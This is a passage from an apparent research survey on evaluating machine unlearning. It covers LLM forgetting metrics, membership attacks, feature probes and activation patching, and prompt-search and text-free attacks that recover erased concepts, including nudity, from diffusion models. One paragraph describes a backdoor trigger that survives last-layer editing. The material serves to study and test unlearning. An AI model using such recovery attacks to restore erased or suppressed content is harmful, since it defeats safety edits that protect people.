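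The higher robustness scores partly reflect a change in the formula. Chen and colleagues apply the compression ratio to a forgetting score instead of a knowledge score. If apparent knowledge doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the original formula gives $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$, while the new one gives $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.95$. BLEU's 0.998 for compression is therefore not comparable with extraction strength's 0.95.

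The models also appear to have hardly learned the facts. In a separate comparison of editing methods, a model fine-tuned on every profile correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the people to be forgotten, while a reference model that never trained on those people's profiles filled in 12.5%. On multiple-choice questions, the two models scored 38.8% and 36.7%. If the models in the metric test learned as little, no metric based on such questions could separate those trained on the facts from those that were not very well. The low faithfulness of fill-in-the-blank accuracy (0.63) and multiple-choice accuracy (0.60) may therefore be weak evidence against those metrics.

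Their ranking of ten editing methods has the same weakness. The overall score is the plain average of forgetting, utility and robustness. The unedited model scored 0.622, the retrained reference 0.638 and the two best methods 0.647. The unedited model outscored three methods, and three others outscored the reference. Gradient ascent had the highest robustness, 0.881, but the model it produced answered nothing correctly on six of seven general tests, which left little for an attacker to recover.

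### Checking the pipeline before the models

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, argue that evaluators should look for such problems before they edit anything. They trained an original model on all the data and a reference model on the retain set only. To pass, a benchmark had to show the original scoring at least 15 percentage points higher than the reference on the forget questions, with nearly equal accuracy on the retain set. MLLMU-Bench failed under their training recipe because the original answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the reference 6.2%. The 15-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a 12.7-point gap on only 100 questions leaves little room to rank methods.

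The usual data also contained repeated questions. MMBench, a popular multiple-choice test about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because most appear several times with the options in a different order. If an evaluator splits the rows at random, about half of the questions to be forgotten also end up in the retain set, so the editing method has to both erase and preserve them.

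Khan and colleagues also checked a lenient scoring rule that accepts any answer containing the correct option letter. When the prompt did not list the options, an untrained model scored 0.87 with the correct letter as the target and 0.84 with a wrong one. On models that had memorized the forget set, this rule shrank the gap between the original and reference models from 0.18 to 0.04, so an evaluator would have concluded there was nothing to forget.

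Coding errors could also hide memorization. A correct training run raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points beyond any general improvement. Training for one pass instead of several reduced the gain to 2 points, and computing the training loss on the prompt as well as the answer removed it. Neither run produced an error message. Two other suspected bugs were harmless.

After fixing these problems, Khan and colleagues edited models from three LLaVA-type families with six methods at three learning rates, for a total of 234 edited models. The references answered between 77% and 82% of the forget questions correctly, since many answers follow from general knowledge. The target was therefore far from zero. They measured each model's distance from it as

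$$D = |\text{FA} - \text{FA}^*| + |\text{RA} - \text{RA}^*|,$$

where FA and RA are accuracy on the forget and retain sets and the stars mark the reference. For LLaVA on MMBench, the original model had accuracies of 0.99 and 0.95 and the reference 0.81 and 0.96, so the unedited model starts at $D = 0.19$. One method, which trains on random wrong answers, had the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate. At the highest rate it also had the largest distance, 1.49, because it had destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to answer.

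Across the 64 models whose retain accuracy fell below 70%, lower forget accuracy went with a *larger* distance from the reference ($D$), with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. Among the 170 models with higher retain accuracy, the correlation was about +0.47. These correlations arise partly because $D$ includes forget accuracy. When Khan and colleagues compared the models' full output probabilities instead, lower forget accuracy went with a larger gap from the reference even among models with higher retain accuracy, though this may be because stronger edits change all outputs more. The common rule that lower forget accuracy is better therefore works only while the model keeps its retain accuracy and its forget accuracy is still above the reference's, and only if matching the reference's forget accuracy is enough.

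Standard training also taught the LLaVA models the specific questions more than the underlying facts. When Khan and colleagues rotated the answer options, the gap between the original and reference models shrank from 0.18 to between 0.05 and 0.07. They therefore trained new models on several option orders and edited those. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the edited models answered 25% of their apparently forgotten questions correctly in all the other option orders, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%. Both experiments used one model family, one training seed and 100 forget questions, so the ScienceQA result shows that hidden knowledge can occur but not how common it is.

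### What an average hides about individuals

Separating 30 models from 30 others tests group averages, but a person who asks a company to delete their data needs to know about one record. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the membership tests common in unlearning research are poor at judging individual records.

Most of these tests, such as Min-K% Prob, apply the same cutoff for surprise to every record. Hayes and colleagues call them population attacks. But some texts are easier to predict than others. Suppose an ordinary sentence has a loss (a measure of surprise) of 0.7 if the model was never trained on it and 0.5 if the model was trained on it and then unlearned it. For an unusual sentence, the values are 2.4 and 2.0. No single cutoff works for both, because the unusual sentence has a higher loss even after training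 and unlearning than the ordinary one has without training. A cutoff of 0.6 for the ordinary sentence and 2.2 for the unusual one would classify both correctly.

A per-example attack sets such a cutoff for each record. The attacker trains many models, some that unlearned the record and some that never saw it, and compares the target model's behavior with that of both groups. In tests on an image classifier and on Google's language model PaLM 2, this attack was much stronger than the population attacks, and methods that had looked private no longer did.

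Averaging across people hides exposure too. If an attacker can only guess about 95 out of 100 people but identifies the other 5 with certainty, overall accuracy is $0.95 \times 50\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 52.5\%$, which looks like near-perfect privacy because guessing alone would give 50%. Hayes and colleagues found large differences in exposure between records. Some editing methods made certain forgotten records safer and others easier to identify. With two leading methods, more than half of the training records that nobody had asked to remove also became more exposed. Records are forgotten at different speeds, but a simple attempt to stop the editing at a different time for each one did not help.

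MUSE and *OpenUnlearning* base their privacy scores on population attacks, so a good score does not rule out that some individuals are exposed. Per-example attacks give better evidence for a privacy claim, but they need many retrained and edited models, which is feasible for small classifiers but usually not for large language models.

### A score with a true zero

Population attacks also have a calibration problem. In one of Khan and colleagues' settings, a membership attack separated forget questions from unseen ones better on the retrained reference (0.19, where 0 is chance) than on the original model (0.01), even though the reference had trained on neither set. One set may just have been easier, but anyone who reads lower scores as better privacy would judge the original model more private, despite its training on the forget data.

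Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, solve this with a game borrowed from cryptography. The evaluator splits a dataset at random into a retain set $\mathcal{R}$, a forget set $\mathcal{F}$ and an equally large test set $\mathcal{T}$. A model trains on $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ and then unlearns $\mathcal{F}$. An attacker $\mathcal{A}$ receives the edited model and records that all come from either $\mathcal{F}$ or $\mathcal{T}$, and must say which. The attacker's advantage is

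$$\text{Adv} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\left|\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \Pr(\mathcal{A} = 1 \mid \mathcal{F}_s) - \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \Pr(\mathcal{A} = 1 \mid \mathcal{T}_s)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains every possible split and $\mathcal{A} = 1$ means that the attacker answers "forget set". The quality of an editing method is 1 minus the advantage of the best possible attacker.

For retraining, this advantage is exactly zero. Each split has a counterpart with $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ swapped. A retrained model depends only on $\mathcal{R}$, which is the same in both splits, so the attacker sees the same model and the same records with the labels exchanged. Any bias the attacker has toward some records therefore cancels out across the two splits.

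Suppose only two records, $a$ and $b$, are outside the retain set. For a model that never saw either record, the attacker answers "forget set" 90% of the time for $a$ and 30% for $b$, because $a$ is easier to predict. If $a$ is in the forget set, the difference is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, which looks like a serious leak. If $b$ is in the forget set instead, the difference is $0.3 - 0.9 = -0.6$, so the average is 0. Now suppose an edited model retains some trace of its forget set, which raises the rate to 95% for $a$ when $a$ is in that set and to 50% for $b$ when $b$ is. The differences become $0.95 - 0.3 = 0.65$ and $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$, and the advantage is their average, $0.25/2 = 0.125$, which reflects only what the training left behind.

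Nobody can run every split or find the best possible attacker, so Tu and colleagues propose the SWAP test, which needs less computation because it uses only a split and its mirror image. With a limited set of attackers, the measured quality is an upper bound, since a stronger attacker might still win. When the attacker judges one record at a time, the advantage is an average over records, which can hide a few exposed people. The game lets the evaluator draw sensitive records more often, which helps if somebody knows in advance which ones they are.

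A model that leaks nothing about membership can still differ from a retrained one, for example by refusing every question about the deleted topic. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines a separate game to test for such differences, in which the attacker sees one model's output and must say whether it came from an edited or a retrained model. The paper uses this game to define success but does not turn it into a practical attack.

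## What measurements inside the model add

Truth ratios, overlap scores and membership attacks all depend on a model's outputs. In a neural network, each layer before the last turns its input into a list of numbers, called features or activations, and the last layer converts the final features into an answer. An edit to only the last layer can therefore stop a model from giving an answer while every earlier layer works as before.

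Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no output score can rule out that an edited model still contains what the original computed. They take any edited model and add the original's features to one of its hidden layers, with zero-weight connections to the output. This leaves every output, and so every output score, unchanged, but the model now contains everything the original had computed. Finding the added features would not show that the model uses them, because they have no effect on any answer.

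### Comparing two models' features

Two training runs can store the same information in different coordinates, so comparing their features number by number is useless. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each model groups the same inputs. Let $X$ hold one model's features, with a row for each image and each column shifted to average zero, and let $Y$ hold the other's. The table $XX^\top$ records how similar the first model makes every pair of images. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables:

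$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}.$$

For example, suppose two models each have a single feature. The first model gives a cat 1, a dog 1 and a truck −2, which groups the cat with the dog. The second gives them 1, −2 and 1, which groups the cat with the truck. The CKA between the models is $9/36 = 0.25$. If the second model gave −1, −1 and 2 instead, the CKA would be 1, because both models would group the cat with the dog.

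In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) tested nine methods for making an image classifier forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, chosen at random. Several did very well on an accuracy-based score, where 1 means that all accuracies match those of a retrained network. DUCK got 0.96, and pseudo-labeling, which trains the network to give each forgotten image its most probable remaining label, got 0.94. But by CKA, all nine edited networks were closer to the original network than to the retrained one.

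To find out why, they repeated the edits on the last layer alone. Several high-scoring methods produced nearly the same features and similar accuracy scores either way, so these methods mostly change the last layer. By contrast, gradient ascent and two others damaged the features so badly that their CKA with the retrained network was about 0.1 or less.

The comparison has a narrow range, however, since the original and retrained networks already had a CKA of about 0.88, presumably because both learned much the same features from the other 900 categories. Kim and colleagues also combine CKA with a measure of how well the features classify new sets of images. By their published numbers, the unedited network would score about 0.81 on this combined measure, higher than six of the nine methods. To widen the range, they make the networks forget the categories most similar to the test images, so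 that retraining changes the features more. As the number of such categories rose from 100 to 300, DUCK and pseudo-labeling kept high accuracy scores, but their feature scores fell.

A single retrained network also can't show how much retrained networks differ from one another. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used ten retrained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. On images of the forgotten class, the reference range for CKA between two retrained networks was 0.78 to 0.84, so an edited network should not be expected to reach 1. The original network averaged 0.58 against the ten. All seven edited networks fell outside the range, including one with a CKA of 0.60 that never identified the forgotten class correctly. An eleventh retrained network, held back as a check, fell inside it.

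This is good evidence that the edits did not reproduce the effects of retraining, but not that the edited networks retained the knowledge. One method scored only 0.09, far below the original network, which looks more like damage from the edit than retained knowledge.

### Training a new last layer

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested more directly for what remains after unlearning. They call unlearning "shallow" when they judge it by the outputs and "deep" when they judge it by the features. They froze the features and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on all the data, including labeled images of the forgotten classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent. The three edited networks' own accuracy on these classes was always below 6% and usually below 1%.

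| Classes forgotten | Original | Retrained | SalUn | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.6 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.7 | 66.9 | 62.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 54.7 |

The last layer has one list of weights for each class, and an image gets a high score for a class when its features line up with those weights. In a well-trained network, the weights point toward the class's average features. After most of the edits, the forgotten class's weights no longer pointed toward its average features, though the features of the forgotten images still clustered together. When Gao and colleagues let the editing methods change only the last layer, accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to almost zero, and accuracy on the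 other classes stayed above 93%. These edits would have passed on the usual scores even though they left every feature unchanged.

The probe results should be compared with the retrained column, because a network that never saw an airplane can still have features, learned from birds and trucks, that separate airplanes from everything else. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's result is about 15 points above the retrained network's, which doesn't mean that 92.6% of the original knowledge remains. The other two methods score below the retrained network. For one CIFAR-100 class, the probe did better on the retrained network than on the original. The gap is uncertain because that class has only 100 test images, but the result gives no sign of residual knowledge. The evidence of residual knowledge is strongest on Tiny-ImageNet, where all three methods score at least 24 points above the retrained network.

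Gao and colleagues noticed how much the probe could recover from the retrained network, but they treat a score below that network's as an improvement. Their fix forces each class's weights to equal its average features. Combined with an existing method called UNSIR, it reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%. That is 46 points below the retrained network's score, which is far too much forgetting by the standard of influence removal.

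Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead set the target as the range of probe scores from five retrained networks. They used 14 methods to make a small network forget the handwritten digit 3, and almost all reduced its accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. Deleting the digit's output unit did not change any probe score. Gradient methods left probe scores higher than those of the retrained networks, while edits that removed whole directions from the features left them lower. No approximate method produced scores within the range on every probe.

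### Copying activations between models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, measure unlearning without training a probe. Their Unlearning Depth Score uses three versions of a language model: a full model trained on all of TOFU, a model retrained without the forget set, and the edited model. Each receives the same question and its correct answer.

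At one layer, they replace the full model's activations with the retrained model's, at the positions where the model predicts the key words of the answer. The full model's later layers then run as usual. If the log-probability of the key words drops, the full model had information at that layer that the retrained model lacks. Call the drop at layer $l$ $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$. They then repeat the test with the edited model's activations and get a drop of $\Delta^{\text{edit}}_l$. The score for one question is

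$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta^{\text{edit}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l},$$

where the sums cover only layers with $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l > 0.05$, and clipping sets ratios below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the full model can use the edited model's activations as well as its own. A score of 1 means that they are no more useful to it than the retrained model's.

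In one case, the answer was "historical fiction", and the edit had trained the model to say it did not know. At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while the edited model's lowered it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the information was still there. Another internal measure, the logit lens, uses the model's output layer to convert a layer's activations directly into word probabilities. It gave 0.801 on the same scale. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the activations that the model's later layers could decode but the output layer alone could not.

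The score also responds to known differences in how much of the forget set a model has learned. In the smallest of three model sizes, a model trained without 10% of the forget set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. The model trained without any of it scores 1 by definition, because it is the baseline.

Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other metrics using the faithfulness and robustness tests of Dorna and colleagues. They changed the robustness formulas to penalize unexpected drops in apparent knowledge as well as rises. Their score ranked first overall.

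| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.932 |
| Logit lens | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.879 |
| Extraction strength | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.859 |
| Truth ratio | 0.542 | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| CKA | 0.051 | 0.648 | 0.026 |

With only 60 models in the faithfulness test, the lead over the truth ratio is about one standard error, so the advantage comes mainly from robustness. CKA's poor result is consistent with the earlier doubts about it, since two models can group inputs differently whether or not one stores more knowledge than the other.

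Because the score is clipped, it can't distinguish the right amount of forgetting from too much. Lee and colleagues ran these tests only on TOFU. The score also depends on the later layers of the full model, which still contains the facts. It measures whether those layers can extract the facts from the edited model's activations, not whether the edited model can. An edit that scrambled the activations badly enough might stop those layers from extracting the facts without removing the information.

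Evaluators need the retrained model only to set the scale. Without it, they can average $\Delta^{\text{edit}}$ alone, which ranked 150 edited models in almost the same order as the scaled score (rank correlation 0.994). But they then can't tell which value corresponds to forgetting as much as the retrained model.

### The probe is a judge too

Researchers who study text models have argued for years about what a probe measures. Much of the argument concerns linear concept erasure, which changes a model's features so that a simple classifier can no longer predict a concept, such as gender, from them. This is a different task from concept erasure in image generators, which aims to stop the model from drawing something.

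*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for success. If $X$ is the features and $Z$ the concept's label, no linear classifier trained with a standard (convex) loss can beat a constant prediction if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every } i,$$

which means that every class has the same average features. The method makes the smallest change that achieves this. The guarantee does not cover other classifiers. If one class always has the feature value 0 and another has −1 or +1 equally often, both average 0, but a classifier that uses the distance from 0 separates them perfectly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is gone.

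A successful probe can also mislead. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that when gender and profession are correlated in the data, a probe for gender can give weight to profession features, even if the gender features alone would let it classify every example correctly. A probe for Harry Potter might similarly lack discriminant validity by partly detecting knowledge of boarding schools or fantasy novels, which the model should keep.

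A probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use. To test for use, researchers can remove the concept from the model's internal representations and see whether its behavior changes, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) does for singular and plural. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the language model BERT one layer at a time, its word predictions worsened most at layer 11, whereas previous research had found that probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.

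Removal tests also need controls. Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use a concept, then applied INLP, a popular removal method that repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction the probe uses. Accuracy on the main task still fell, in some cases to chance level, so a removal test would have wrongly indicated that the classifiers used the concept.

An established control is to delete the same number of random directions and compare the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used this control to compare INLP with LEACE and a similar method. Removing grammatical dependencies with INLP cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but deleting random directions cut it to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical dependencies. With LEACE, removing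 detailed parts of speech lowered accuracy to 71.0%, while the random control left it at 94.0%, which is sound evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words.

Unlearning researchers could borrow this control, but if an edited model no longer gives the forgotten answers, a removal test may have no behavior left to disrupt. The test would be more useful for derived capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning that improved through training on data the model should have forgotten.

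The more powerful a probe is, the harder it is to tell whether the knowledge comes from the model or the probe. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a text-generating decoder on each layer's activations, using some of the forget set's answers, and tests it on others. The decoder can catch information that a multiple-choice probe would miss, but it may also learn to guess the test answers from the training ones. Training the same decoder on the activations of a model retrained without the forget set would show how much of its success comes from the decoder itself.

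### Which claims need internal evidence

Internal evidence is relevant to influence removal when the claim covers the whole model and not just its outputs. The evidence must then show that the model differs from a retrained model, and preferably from several. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, trained a network on poisoned images and edited its last layer, after which a small patch triggered the planted error only 1.5% of the time. When they probed the features entering that layer, the rate was still 94%, compared with 1.5% for a clean network. For a trigger made of faint noise, the probe reached 100% on the edited network but also 58% on the clean one. The first result is strong evidence that the training data's influence remains, and the second is much weaker evidence.

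A probe result is irrelevant when the goal is to suppress content in a model that a company runs on its own servers. Users see only the outputs, so a filter that reliably blocks the content is enough, even though it leaves every feature inside the model intact.

Information left inside a model matters more once the weights are published, because anyone who downloads the model can train a new last layer, as Gao and colleagues did. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that most approximate methods leave recoverable information in the middle layers, and warns that people may share and reuse such models believing they are safe. But a probe score doesn't measure how much effort it would take to make the model produce the content again, so a claim of suppression for published weights needs a direct test of recovery.

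## Image models: erasure scores set against recovery tests

Researchers have built many direct tests of whether erased concepts can be recovered from image generators. Each starts with an edited model that seldom generates the target concept when the prompt names it. The evaluator then changes the input, the generation process, or the weights, and counts how often the concept reappears. If a low score on standard prompts meant that the concept was gone, these counts would be low too.

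*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports recovery tests on seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erased concepts were ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three artists' styles. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of about 50 steps. In the table, "optimized input" means that a search fitted the input to the target, which is the erased concept. For "started image", the unedited model took the first 10 steps and the edited model finished the picture. For "masked image", the edited model filled a blank square in a picture of the target. The last column gives the model's accuracy when asked for concepts that were not erased. STEREO is an editing method that searches for inputs that bring the target back and trains the model against them.

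| Method | Standard prompts | Optimized input | Started image | Masked image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 61.7% | 52.2% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 68.2% | 71.7% |
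| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| Unedited model | – | – | 78.0% | 77.7% | – |

All seven edits succeeded by the measure in the first column. With an optimized input, however, the model edited with UCE generated the target in 71.2% of images, while the score for gradient ascent did not change.

The masked-image column is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most damaging. The blank square covered only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier classified the whole picture, so it could often recognize a church from the unmasked parts. That would explain why even gradient ascent scored 61.7%. Lu and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity to the target inside the square alone. The edited models scored between 22.7 and 26.9 and the unedited model scored 29.5, so what the edited models generated in the square did resemble the target less.

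Even with ordinary prompts, the results depended on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE rarely produced their targets with the default sampler, but did so 13% to 21% of the time with two other common samplers. A user could change the sampler without meaning to recover an erased concept.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues attribute the differences to two ways an edit could work. At each step, a diffusion model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference to steer the image toward the prompt. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit changes where the target's name steers the image, but the model can still draw the target. In "destruction-based removal", the name still steers toward the target, but the edit has made the target improbable, even without a prompt.

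Edits that make a model avoid a concept should produce different substitutes from edits that destroy its knowledge of the concept. Asked for a church, an avoiding model might draw a kitchen one time and a beach the next. A model that has lost its knowledge of churches is still guided toward a church, so it should consistently draw the nearest thing it can, perhaps a barn. Lu and colleagues tracked the substitutes as they made each edit stronger. Gradient ascent and the task vector moved the images steadily away from the original concept, and the images often converged on one substitute. ESD-x and ESD-u changed the images abruptly, and the substitutes varied. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an avoiding model can sometimes be consistent too.

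They conclude on their project page that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The results suggest that the methods differ in degree more than they fall into two distinct classes. STEREO's models completed only 3.2% of the targets when the unedited model had taken 5 steps, but 21.2% when it had taken 10. The task-vector model resisted optimized inputs but still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

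### The order survives better than the level

A standard-prompt score could be useless as a measure of how much remains and still rank the methods correctly. Spearman's rank correlation checks this. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

The table above lists the methods from lowest to highest on standard prompts. On optimized inputs, their ranks from top to bottom are 3, 1, 4, 2, 6, 5 and 7. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 12, so

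$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.79.$$

Standard-prompt scores are therefore a fairly good basis for choosing a method, but it would be badly wrong to read UCE's 4.4% as nearly complete removal. With only seven methods, a correlation of 0.79 just reaches the usual 5% significance level. The order at the top is also unreliable, since STEREO, gradient ascent and ESD-u scored within one point of each other on standard prompts but 6.3%, 0.6% and 31.8% on optimized inputs.

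A second set of results shows that the order does not always hold. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used a more powerful prompt search to test six edited models for each of five targets. The last column of the table gives Spearman's correlation between their two sets of scores.

| Target | No search | New search | Rank correlation |
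|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.8–52.8% | 33.0–97.6% | 1.00 |
| Church | 1.0–84.6% | 8.6–92.2% | 1.00 |
| Nudity | 1.8–49.6% | 2.4–70.6% | 0.77 |
| Garbage truck | 0.2–28.4% | 1.0–66.4% | 0.26 |
| Parachute | 0.2–29.8% | 2.0–60.4% | 0.14 |

The search did not change the order of the methods for Van Gogh and churches. However, the standard scores barely predicted which models would resist the search for garbage trucks and parachutes. One likely reason is that five of the six parachute models scored below 4% without a search, which left little difference between them.

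These results also show that a low recovery score proves little. The model that ESD edited to remove Van Gogh scored 6.6% on P4D and 5.4% on UDA, two older prompt searches, but 64.0% on the new one. For churches, UDA recovered the target from ESD's model in only 4.8% of images, while ordinary requests produced it in 20.2%, so the search itself had failed. A recovery score is therefore at best a lower bound on what someone could get out of the model, and any method's score may rise under a better test.

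### The tests also track damage

A table of methods and tests can be read as a Campbell–Fiske matrix. The two traits here are the ability to draw the erased concept, which is measured in several ways, and the ability to draw everything else. The entries below are rank correlations across Lu and colleagues' seven methods.

| | Standard prompts | Optimized input | Started image | Masked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
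| Optimized input | 0.79 | | | |
| Started image | 0.79 | 1.00 | | |
| Masked image | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 | |
| Unrelated concepts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The convergent evidence looks excellent, but discriminant validity fails. Optimized inputs and started images give the model very different help, yet they rank the seven methods identically. In the last row, accuracy on unrelated concepts, which is a different trait from erasure, predicts the standard-prompt ranking better than any recovery test does. It also predicts the ranking on optimized inputs better than the standard-prompt score does. The damage each edit did to the model's other pictures is enough to predict the erasure ranking almost perfectly.

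Thorough erasure may itself do more damage, so this doesn't prove that the tests measure only damage. Comparing methods that did similar damage helps separate thoroughness from damage. ESD-u and ESD-x differ by only one point on unrelated concepts, but their scores on optimized inputs are 34 points apart. Gradient ascent and STEREO did nearly the same damage, but STEREO's models completed far more of the started images. The recovery tests therefore detect something besides damage, but seven methods are too few to show how much.

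The choice of judge also matters here. Lu and colleagues scored the images from standard prompts with a classifier and by CLIP similarity to the target's name. Across the seven methods, the two scores have a rank correlation of only 0.25. Gradient ascent has the second-lowest classifier score but the highest CLIP score. If the gradient ascent models replace each target with something similar, as the account of destruction predicts, both scores could be accurate, and the evaluator has to decide whether something similar to a church counts as a church.

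### A test that uses no text

Most editing methods change how the model responds to words, and most recovery tests search for words that still produce the erased concept. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test that leaves the prompt empty and checks whether the edited model can still produce a given picture of the target. Their later paper on VisualErase compared this test with six others that work through prompts or their numerical equivalents. These are the results, in percent, after three methods had erased Taylor Swift.

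| Test | Unedited | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 100 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MMA | 42 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| RAB | 56 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| P4D | 100 | 98 | 0 | 4 |
| UDA | 100 | 98 | 0 | 8 |
| CCE | 84 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| TINA+ (no text) | 100 | 96 | 94 | 6 |

After STEREO, the model scored zero for Taylor Swift on all six text-based tests and 94% on the one without text. Because the six tests share a route into the model, their zeros don't independently confirm one another. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, their agreement partly reflects a shared method. Taylor Swift was an extreme case. In the *TINA+* paper, Xiang and colleagues report scores without text of 46% for Elon Musk and 64% for Adam Lambert after STEREO, compared with 98% and 94% after ESD. STEREO therefore made some difference even without text, at least for those two.

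The next table compares UDA with the text-free test for two other targets. Xiang and colleagues used a style classifier for Van Gogh and their vision-language rule for nudity.

| Method | Van Gogh, UDA | Van Gogh, no text | Nudity, UDA | Nudity, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.0% | 76.0% | 39.8% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 32.0% | 60.0% | 5.6% | 39.0% |
| FMN | 56.0% | 70.0% | 38.7% | 44.9% |
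| AC | 77.0% | 72.0% | – | – |
| SPM | 88.0% | 74.0% | – | – |
| UCE | – | – | 7.7% | 41.5% |
| MACE | 56.0% | 72.0% | 7.7% | 43.2% |
| RECE | 64.0% | 72.0% | 2.1% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.0% | 68.0% | 0.7% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | – | – | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Van Gogh, the two tests rank the eight older methods similarly (rank correlation 0.93), although AdvUnlearn scores 2% on one and 68% on the other. On nudity, the rank correlation is −0.53. Taken at face value, this would mean that methods that better resist prompt searches tend to leave more of the concept in the model.

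The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The text-free nudity percentages fit 118 cases. At a true rate of 42.4%, one such percentage has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.424 \times 0.576}{118}} \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 points, and the difference between two methods has one of about 6.4 points. The lowest and highest of the eight older methods differ by 8.5 points, or 1.3 standard errors. A chi-squared test for any difference among the eight gives 3.0, while chance alone would give 7 on average. Comparing the methods case by case might reveal smaller differences, since they all faced the same targets. On the published totals, the test can't tell the older methods from one another or from the unedited model, so their order is noise, and so is any correlation with it.

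Changing the judge confirms this. When NudeNet scores the same images, the correlation between the two tests changes from −0.53 to +0.65. The two judges' rankings of the methods correlate at 0.95 on UDA but only 0.06 on the text-free test. The text-free test does support a cruder conclusion about nudity, that eight edits with very different results on prompts made no detectable difference without prompts. For Van Gogh, with 50 cases per method, it also separates STEREO from the unedited model by 30 points, or about three standard errors.

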